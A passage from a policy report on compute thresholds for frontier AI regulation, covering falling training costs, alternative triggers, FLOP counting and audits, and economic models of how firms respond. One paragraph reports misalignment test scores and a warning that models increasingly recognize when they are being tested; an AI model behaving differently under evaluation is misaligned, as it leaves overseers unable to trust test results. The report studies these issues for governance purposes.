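| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

To keep covering the same capability, officials would have to lower the threshold by about 14 percent every month. If they revised it only once a year, they would have to set it each January at the level needed that December. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in January, that level would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislature that took two years to act would have to set the threshold at 1/36 of the level current evidence supported. Even the EU's lower threshold would, after about 15 months, stop covering a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

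The workload would grow quickly. In the simplified example from the section on thresholds, developers release 15 models a year for each factor of ten in compute, and the largest run is now ten times the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 114 new models crossed it over four years. If the threshold fell sixfold a year instead, 184 would cross it, 77 of them in the fourth year. By then many of the developers would be small. At the report's round price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run at that year's threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would cost less than half a million dollars, even if chips got no cheaper.

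A threshold for finding new dangers has to rise instead. After three years, the two thresholds would be nearly 14,000 times apart, compared with about 1,000 times at the older rate of progress. A law meant to serve both purposes would need two thresholds. It could require broad testing above the higher one and a short test for a single known danger above the lower one.

The sixfold figure is an average across general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. If an official halved the threshold every nine months while the compute needed actually fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be almost six times too high after two years. Epoch AI adds that regular updates would be enough if better pretraining were the only change. But developers also keep adding new kinds of training, which is a bigger difficulty because nobody can yet predict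 their effects well. Even a schedule that was right last year may therefore be wrong for the next generation of models.

### Why a poor filter can still be useful

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence, because a first filter only needs to work better than the alternatives. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. It also notes that auditors can check compute after training and compare it across companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found another property of a model that works better as a trigger.

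Compute can still help a regulator choose which models to examine even if it becomes a less accurate guide to capability. Suppose developers release 200 models, a regulator can examine 20, and capability and the logarithm of compute both follow bell curves. The 20 models trained with the most compute would include about 11 of the 20 most capable if the correlation is 0.8, and six or seven if it is 0.5. A random selection of 20 would include two on average.

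Even the weaker filter is three times better than chance, so it is worth using if it takes almost no effort to apply. But it misses two-thirds of the models that matter most. A government could tolerate that if it had other ways to find them, as the EU does. It would be a serious failure in a law that places no duties on developers below the threshold, and worse in a cap, which would stop 13 or 14 less capable models while allowing the same number of more capable ones.

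The evidence so far doesn't show how strongly training compute correlates with capability. Most published comparisons involve models from the same few companies, all near the frontier, where compute varies by perhaps a factor of ten and differences in method matter a great deal. Across all models, from those small enough to run on a phone to the largest, compute varies by a factor of many thousands and probably predicts capability quite well. Compute is therefore more useful for screening out the thousands of small models than for ranking the top few dozen.

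### What each replacement can know before training

The main alternatives to a compute threshold are to regulate companies instead of models, to use pretraining loss, or to test capabilities directly. They differ in how much officials can know before a training run begins.

| Trigger | What officials can know before training | What it tends to miss | What it tends to cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
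| Training compute | The planned number of FLOP | Efficient or distilled models | Large runs with no dangerous abilities |
| Company spending | Last year's accounts | Small firms that use cheap methods | Harmless models from large firms |
| Pretraining loss | A forecast from smaller runs | Gains from reinforcement learning | Strong base models that perform poorly after post-training |
| Capability tests | Results for earlier models, and forecasts | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Models that do well on tests but less well in practice |

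Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, applying frontier rules to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. They think this would cover five to ten American firms. US regulators already oversee insurers and financial firms as companies, because risky products in those industries change faster than the rules can. A developer could check from its accounts whether the rules apply, and it would remain covered if it changed its training methods.

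Regulating the company also lets the law address dangers that can't be identified from any single model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of secret training methods and sabotage of a developer's internal safety systems by its own staff. A developer that used a powerful model only internally would also have duties. Officials could collect evidence while a danger was still unfamiliar, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the main purpose of frontier regulation for now.

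Like a compute threshold, a spending test becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and $3 million in two. A firm that spent only that much would be exempt from any rule aimed at companies with billion-dollar budgets. Spending is therefore a good guide to which firms might develop the next unexpected capability, but it poorly predicts who can reproduce an existing one.

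Spending also doesn't identify which of a company's models officials should examine. A large developer may train hundreds of models a year, most of them small experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow some requirements to depend on the properties of individual models, and compute could still be useful there. The law would use spending to choose the companies and compute to decide which of their models to examine first, so a mistake in the FLOP count would no longer free a company from all its duties. This differs from the mixed tests described earlier, in which a company has to exceed a compute threshold before its spending matters.

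OpenAI has proposed a trigger based on pretraining loss. In its article, Pachocki argues that developers should agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Unlike FLOP, loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute, and developers can forecast it before a run. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, and different companies measure it on different data. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that developers could manipulate the loss figure if it became a limit.

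IT之家 also reports results that give some reason to doubt that better pretraining always means more danger. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, the large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, compared with 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5. Kaplan cautions that such results are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

### Tests of capability

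Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than any other trigger does. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers also decide in advance which results would be intolerable without further safeguards, such as a finding that a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties.

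The result of such a test depends heavily on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. AISI estimates that the best models have a time horizon of about two hours on cybersecurity tasks when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when limited to 50 million. A law covering models with a time horizon of eight hours or more would therefore apply to them only under the higher limit. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

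The most dangerous abilities are therefore the easiest to miss, because models run out of budget first on the longest tasks. The error may also grow, since AISI found that the horizon for models released over the past year rose about 60 percent faster when it measured with the larger budget. A law that relied on tests would have to set a minimum budget and increase it as models improved. AISI is trying to identify budgets large enough to be informative and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

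Tests are also noisy near the frontier. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on software tasks, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If the law had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR in November, found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

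Before a run begins, officials can only test the previous model or extrapolate from smaller runs, though once it is under way they can also examine the unfinished model. These methods work best for abilities people already know how to measure. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects new abilities as OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but that the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If regulation is triggered by test results, an ability that nobody has thought to test for cannot bring a model under the rules.

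The US executive order of June 2026 uses capability instead of a FLOP count to identify the models that fall under a voluntary scheme for early government access. It provides for a classified benchmark to measure that capability. Secrecy helps because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and the questions can draw on knowledge about weapons or hacking that would be unsafe to publish.

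It also makes the errors harder to find. Outside researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures real danger, whether testers gave the model enough tokens, or whether officials applied the same standard to every company. A developer planning a run can calculate the run's FLOP count and look up its own spending, but it can't calculate how a model it hasn't trained will score on a secret test. Precautions that have to start with the run, such as protecting the parameters from theft, therefore still need a trigger the developer can work out in advance.

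## Counting compute and checking the count

A developer can calculate a run's FLOP count in advance only if it knows which operations the rule counts. Thresholds, caps and charges all need an agreed list of these operations, and so do many rules that never mention compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a required delay before a company may use a new model internally, which auditors can check only if they know what all of the company's chips are doing.

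A reporting threshold can work with a rough count, because an error matters only for models near the threshold. In the earlier example with 15 new models a year for each factor of ten in compute, if counts can be wrong by 30 percent either way, about four models a year are close enough to the threshold to end up on the wrong side. If counts can be wrong by 6 percent, fewer than one model a year is that close. A cap needs a more exact count, because every company that wants more compute than the cap allows will train right up to it. Under a charge on compute, any error changes how much a company pays.

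### What to count

A counting rule should be practical, leave little room for interpretation, and not discourage safety work. If safety tests counted toward a cap, for instance, each test would leave the developer less compute for training.

What else to include depends on the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to find dangerous models, officials should count the compute that made a model more capable. If it is to slow a company's research, they should count all the compute the company learned from, including failed runs. A run that the developer abandons before starting again from scratch adds nothing to the finished model, so it belongs only in the research count. If a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy contributed to the model and belongs in both counts.

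In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that cover counting compute. They are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pretraining run. If another company later modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties once its own training exceeds a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model poses systemic risk and the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the company must instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP, which in this example is a tenth of the usual threshold.

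Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter of the first model. Training on this text passes on some of the first model's abilities, so a compute count meant to find capable models should include the operations used to generate it.

The same reasoning applies to teacher models, whose abilities a smaller model can largely copy. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the total for a distilled or quantised model includes the compute of the original. A quantised model is a copy stored with less precise numbers. This works well for a threshold but badly for a charge, which should count each operation once. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and five students with 10^25 each. It has performed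 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but the official totals of the six models add up to 1.25 × 10^27.

How to count operations in different number formats is harder to settle. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or shorter, less exact ones, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission lets developers estimate compute from either chip usage or the model's architecture. The architecture method gives the same total in any format, but an estimate that multiplied chip-hours by the 16-bit speed would miss about half the operations in an 8-bit run. Counting every operation equally, whatever its format, makes more sense for finding capable models, provided the shorter numbers do little harm to training.

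Estimates of compute from chip-hours can be wrong even when the format is clear, because chips rarely run at their rated speed and the estimate depends on an accurate measurement of the speed they reached. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's worked examples, in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. At the 400 trillion that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the same hours would come to 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18 percent less.

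### One model with several totals

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table adds the other work that a rule might count.

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Post-training before release | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data with a 500-billion-parameter model | 1.0 | 8.5 |
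| Fine-tuning six months after release | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| An earlier pretraining run that the developer abandoned | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Training the teacher model | 20.0 | 30.5 |

Without the last two rows, the model stays below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Adding the abandoned run puts it above. If the developer had used 8-bit operations for the final run and the rule counted them at half weight, the total would drop from 10.5 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. None of this affects whether the model is covered in the EU, because the final pretraining run alone is six times the EU threshold.

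The total can also grow after release. Even if the abandoned run doesn't count, a second round of fine-tuning as large as the first would raise the total from 9.3 to 10.1, and duties would begin for a model that customers had been using for months.

Under a charge on compute, every row affects what the developer owes. At $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the developer would owe $6 million for the final run alone, $10.5 million for everything except the teacher, and $30.5 million with the teacher included. A cap of 10^26 FLOP that included abandoned runs would force the developer to shrink its final run because an earlier one had gone wrong.

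### Who can check

Governments have so far relied mostly on what companies report. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer notifying the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP must give its compute estimate and the method behind it. The Commission can then ask for more information. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify the figures.

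An official with the right records can still do a useful check by hand. They can estimate the total compute from the number of parameters and tokens, then estimate it again from the chip-hours and measured speed. If the two estimates differ by much more than the uncertainty in the speed, the developer needs to explain the difference.

Outsiders can also estimate how much compute a company has altogether. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gave such estimates for five frontier developers, with 90 percent credible intervals. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the company's yearly power figures and works out how many chips that power could run. Such estimates can expose an implausible company total, but they do not show how much compute went into any one model.

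Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods of monitoring or controlling compute on how close they are to use. The table shows five that could help check a count.

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody bills for chips a developer owns | Usable now |
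| Software that recognises training | Which jobs look like AI training | Results come from cooperative data centres | Usable now in those conditions |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who is paying for a large run | Providers would have to coordinate | Needs engineering work |
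| Meters on the chips | Operations each chip performs | No working prototype | Needs research |

The software for recognising training was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs, but it is less useful if training jobs are rare. If 1 job in 100 is a training run and the software is wrong about 5 percent of jobs of either kind, only about one in six of the jobs it flags will be training. Officials would do better to start with the largest jobs and use the software to sort them.

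Meters on the chips would measure operations most directly. H100s already contain counters for this, but the counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, and that getting enough of them into use would take another 4 years. Even if work started now, governments could not rely on the meters before 2032.

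*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works with existing chips and might be ready sooner. Devices on the network record the data passing between chips. The company keeps the recordings and gives the verifier only a signed digital fingerprint of each, which would not match if anyone changed the recording. The verifier later picks some recordings at random, and a secure system that both sides trust examines them and repeats parts of the work. This lets the verifier confirm the company's account without seeing its code or its customers' data.

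People disagree about how ready such tools are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the jobs using the most compute to see whether they are capability research. David (in Somerville)'s December 2026 LessWrong post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, though its author is not an expert. In August, the think tank IFP called for a research consortium, hardware testbeds and a first fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that much remains to be built.

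Much of this disagreement is about how far the two sides trust each other. Rival countries would need proof that neither could fake. A government regulating companies on its own territory can demand records, interview staff and send in auditors, so it can start with much simpler tools.

Auditors inside a company can also find out what a job was for, which meters can't measure. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would go further by having independent evaluators work inside frontier companies with access like an employee's.

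Even a perfect audit of known data centres cannot show whether a company has declared all its compute. Lifland treats this as a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located only 15 percent of them in specific buildings. That search covered only large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect checks at declared sites to keep working as thresholds fall, but they do not expect the same of the search for hidden sites.

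### A log of all a company's compute

The most detailed recent proposal would cover everything a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a method in four steps:

1. The company logs every job in a database. Each entry gives the GPU-hours used (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip), the type of work, who ran it, the type of chip and the time. Research entries also include the code and data, and link to any other jobs that the first one started.
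2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and staff then decide which jobs contributed to capabilities. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its conversion rates, known discrepancies and an estimated error rate.
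4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Their example shows a company's compute before and after a limit on capabilities work, in percent.

| Use | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work later used for training | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Screening for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

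Each report would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had classed as not contributing to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that class were misclassified, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26 percent for one report, but over 99 percent for a year of fortnightly reports. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

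The log records chip time, not FLOP, so it suits a limit on research better than a threshold for a single model. Counting chip time also avoids part of the argument about number formats, although someone still has to decide how many H100 hours equal one hour on a newer chip.

Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail if a company were determined to mislead the auditors, but they estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Nobody has yet tried the proposal at a frontier company, and Dean and Larsen write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

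### What a 6 percent error would mean

How much a 6 percent error affects a cap depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose the law limits capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute, a limit for which Dean and Larsen estimate the resulting delay. If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could really be using 21 percent. That is 40 percent more compute for research than the law allows, or about three months of growth if compute quadruples each year. To be sure that actual use stayed within 15 percent, officials would have to limit reported use to 9 percent, and a company that counted correctly would lose two-fifths of its allowance.

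If the error is instead 6 percent of the research figure, actual use would be at most 15.9 percent, and the excess would equal about two weeks of growth. An error of that size would also matter little for a cap on single runs, because with the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a run 6 percent over the cap has a loss only 0.3 percent lower than one at the cap. In the imaginary model, the choice of what to count changed the total by 75 percent even without the teacher, so lawmakers would gain more from a clear definition of what counts than from a more precise audit.

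Under a tax, the effect of an undercount depends on how steeply the rate rises. At a constant $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, a 6 percent undercount reduces a $10 million bill by $600,000. Under the earlier example's rising tax on research compute, a company that uses 10 units owes $360 million. If auditors record only 9.4 units, its bill falls by 19 percent to $292 million, because the missing compute would have been taxed at the highest rate.

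Random errors would roughly cancel out over many tax bills, but the corrections probably would not, because companies will check carefully for mistakes that raised their bills and have less reason to look for mistakes that lowered them. Tax auditors would therefore need to search for undercounts themselves.

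## How models expect firms to respond to each design

A firm may sincerely support a law whose requirements it would never adopt alone, because it makes different comparisons when it supports a law, joins a voluntary scheme or obeys a law. When a firm decides whether to support a proposed law, it compares a market in which the law binds everyone with one in which it binds nobody. When it decides whether to join a voluntary scheme, it has to assume that some rivals will stay out. Once a law is in force, it compares the cost of obeying with the expected penalty for breaking it.

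### The participation condition

A firm joins a voluntary scheme if

payoff inside the scheme ≥ payoff outside it

A firm will join a scheme only if it expects to do at least as well by joining as by staying out. Economists call this the participation condition. A government can meet it by making the scheme more attractive or by making staying out less attractive.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, assumes a company will not volunteer for a mechanism that can halt its product. It suggests a liability safe harbour, which caps the damages a company owes if it can prove it stayed within agreed limits. Suppose joining costs a developer $30 million a year, and the developer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $5 billion in damages. A $1 billion cap cuts its expected damages from $50 million to $10 million a year, so it joins. Victims of an accident could then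 receive $4 billion less.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reserving the latest AI chips for developers that submit to oversight, which would put those that stay out at a disadvantage. The scheme would be close to compulsory for a developer that cannot train without those chips.

A good scheme also keeps out firms whose models don't comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million, and a licence is worth $50 million to a developer whose model passes. A developer whose compliant model has a 90 percent chance of passing expects $45 million and pays the fee. One whose non-compliant model has a 15 percent chance expects $7.5 million and stays out. The regulator doesn't need to look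 inside either model. But a small firm that would earn only $8 million from the licence also stays out, no matter how safe its model is.

Setting aside a technical condition, Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant. Rules with several tests often fail this condition. Suppose a developer's service must refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous biology requests and more than 80 percent of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 99 percent of the biology requests and 70 percent of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Neither complies, but a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 84.5 percent of both kinds. An attacker could keep asking until the weaker model answered. To exclude every such mixture, the regulator would have to require an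 average refusal rate above 90 percent, which would also exclude a developer whose single model refuses 85 percent of each kind. Hybrid designs are especially prone to this problem because they often add tests.

### A strict rule that may fail or a mild one that will probably pass

Suppose a strict rule would cut expected harm by 50 percent but has only a 30 percent chance of taking effect, because companies oppose it. A mild rule would cut harm by 20 percent and has a 90 percent chance of taking effect. The strict rule's expected cut is 15 percent and the mild rule's is 18 percent, so the mild rule is better. Given these reductions in harm, the strict rule is better only if its chance of taking effect is more than two-fifths of the mild rule's, which in this case means more than 36 percent.

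This comparison leaves out how one law affects the next. Suppose the government can try again to pass the strict rule a few years later. If it tries the strict rule both times, with a 30 percent chance of passing each time, the expected cut in harm is 25.5 percent. If it tries the mild rule first, the result depends on the chance that the strict rule later replaces it. The table assumes that if the mild rule fails, the strict rule still has a 30 percent chance of passing.

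| Chance that the strict rule later replaces the mild one | Expected cut in harm after both attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 19.5 percent |
| 22 percent | 25.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 27.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |

A mild rule can block a stricter one if legislators consider the problem solved, or if it overrides stricter local laws. It can also make a stricter rule easier to introduce later by creating the agency, auditors and compute records that rule would need. A company's support for the mild rule doesn't show which will happen, since a company that fears the strict rule has good reason to support a mild one instead.

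### Laboratories in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical laboratories developing AI that can outperform top experts. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. Developing this AI earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three, so each bears only a third of the loss its own speed causes the industry.

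A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. The required reduction is

racing laboratory: *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

common rule for all: *r*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay, while a common rule that maximizes the industry's total payoff requires only 0.25.

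In the model, racing laboratories follow the full-speed path described earlier, which takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts the share of compute used for research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, extends development to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The table applies Gan's payoff formula to four situations, with the payoff from racing set at 100.

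| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75 percent | 100 |
| It follows the common rule alone | 57 percent | 79 |
| All three follow the rule | 6 percent | 330 |
| It alone breaks the rule and spends 5 percent on research | 19 percent | 570 |

A laboratory in this position should support the law, because the law would raise its payoff from 100 to 330. It should not follow the rule alone, because its rivals would cut their research shares only from 50 to 35 percent and would almost certainly win the prize. If the law passed, the laboratory would gain by secretly breaking it. Even a fine that took everything from a violator would deter it only if the chance of getting caught was above 42 percent, so reliable inspection matters more than a large fine for a rule of this kind.

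The laboratory's support depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the best common rule raises the laboratory's payoff by only about a fifth. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The fierce race is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a prediction.

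Rules that require safety work but don't limit speed reduce risk less in this model. If every laboratory has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. The laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which offsets part of the gain. They can do this easily because, in the model, they earn no income from serving customers during development. Gan applies the same reasoning to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed. A compute threshold that only triggers tests would also leave each laboratory with the same reason to race.

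In Gan's calculation, increasing the number of laboratories from two to four also raises the share of compute each devotes to research from 11 to 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. A rule that makes entry easier could therefore speed up the race, although Gan assumes that every new laboratory has as much compute as the existing ones, and few newcomers do.

Firms may sometimes slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible when capability gets ahead of safety. The firms always race if disaster risk, the rate of safety improvement and their current earnings are all low, and always pace themselves if all three are high. In between, either outcome is possible. In Gan's model, by contrast,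 laboratories choose one research share and keep it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. A compute threshold could help if it required developers to report models they use only internally. A cautious firm could then check whether its rival had slowed down too, although the requirement would not force either firm to do so.

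### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which a team can promise to be careful and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. Being careful reduces a team's payoff and limits it to speed 1. A careless team avoids that reduction and moves at a higher speed *s*, but may lose all its gains in a disaster. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

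When the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, the teams as a group do better if they are careless. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams choose to be careful without any rule. With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two limits, the group would do better if everyone were careful, but teams tend to become careless.

Penalties for every careless team can help in the middle range, but when they are easy to impose and effective, they also deter teams from taking worthwhile risks when the risk is below 33 percent. Voluntary commitments avoid this because, when the risk is low, most teams refuse to commit and go fast without a penalty. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to commit, be careful with others who commit, and punish those who break their promise. Teams that follow this strategy are careless towards anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing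 brings no advantage over them. But if punishment is weak, some teams commit and then cheat.

This design appeals to a government because it doesn't have to know the risk in advance. But in this model, a disaster destroys only the careless team's own gains. Han and colleagues' case for letting firms refuse is therefore reasonable for product failures that mainly hurt the seller, but weak for a catastrophe that one refusing firm could inflict on everyone.

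Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, finds that rewarding those who keep a commitment promotes cooperation better than punishing those who break it, if the budget is large enough. This result supports the audit discounts that Jensen suggested.

### Rules for one firm in a chain

Many companies sell products built on another company's model, so a rule for one firm changes what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general developer that makes a model and a specialist that adapts it. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for safer products, and the firms share the revenue. In the simplest example, with an equal split, their profits are

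developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The table shows what happens when the regulator sets minimum safety levels.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer stops spending on safety because the law forces the specialist to do the work. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist lowers safety this way, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect whenever the two firms share the revenue.

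In the last row, both firms earn a third more than without regulation. Each benefits from the other's safety spending, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to spend more, so they might ask for a law that binds both. If a minimum is too strict, the firms abandon the product. With an equal split and a minimum only for the specialist, this happens once the minimum exceeds 2, because neither firm can then make a profit.

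*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which also models a provider and the firms that use its model, does not find the backfiring result. In its model, rules for those firms do not reduce anyone's investment, though a very strict rule may lead them to stop using the provider's model. A compute threshold avoids the pattern in the second row because it puts most duties on the company that trains the large model. A government that raised the threshold and relied instead on rules for particular uses would come closer to that pattern.

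The shared gains depend on customers paying for safety. Customers pay for reliability, but they don't pay extra to protect strangers from a rare catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives another reason developers might gain from a mandate. One company's accident could make the public distrust the whole industry, so a rule that stops firms from free-riding on others' safety spending could raise the industry's profits.

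### Learning where the line is

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. Each simulation has 80 firms and a legal limit on risky conduct. The table compares five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7 percent | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1 percent | 0.202 |
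| Precise, tightened after harm or clustering | 40.9 percent | 0.194 |
| Precise, set by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 38.2 percent | 0.183 |
| Precise, with varied audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0 percent | 0.177 |

A precise rule makes the limit easier to find, so more firms cluster near it. Moving the limit reduces harm a little but hardly changes the clustering. In the last row, the check on actual harm, which lets the regulator act against a firm inside the limit, accounts for most of the reduction in harm. Without it, harm rises from 0.177 to 0.197. Raising the audit rate by a third, without the check or the varied audits, leaves harm at 0.196.

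He invented the firms' costs and options, so the sizes of these effects are not evidence about AI companies. The mechanism still applies to compute rules, because few legal limits are as precise as a number of FLOP. The EU's power to designate a dangerous model below its threshold resembles the check on actual harm. A vague rule did about as well as the best precise one, but a developer planning a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would find the vague rule much harder to work with.

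### Which design each kind of firm should prefer

No published model appears to compare thresholds, per-run penalties and hybrid designs directly when risk is uncertain and firms can refuse to comply. Gan's comparison of risk ceilings and other pacing rules assumes that the laboratory obeys. Bornstein and Bedi show that companies use less compute when they need allowances, but their model requires companies to take part. The preferences below therefore combine results from separate models with the simple costs in the next table.

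The table uses the round figure of $100 million given earlier as the price of 10^26 FLOP. It shows the duties and the charge as percentages of each run's cost.

| Firm | Planned run (FLOP) | $5 million of duties above 10^25 FLOP | Charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^27 | 0.5 percent | 10 percent | Cuts the run by 90 percent |
| Follower | 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 percent | 10 percent | Halves the run |
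| Newcomer | 2 × 10^25 | 25 percent | 10 percent | No effect |

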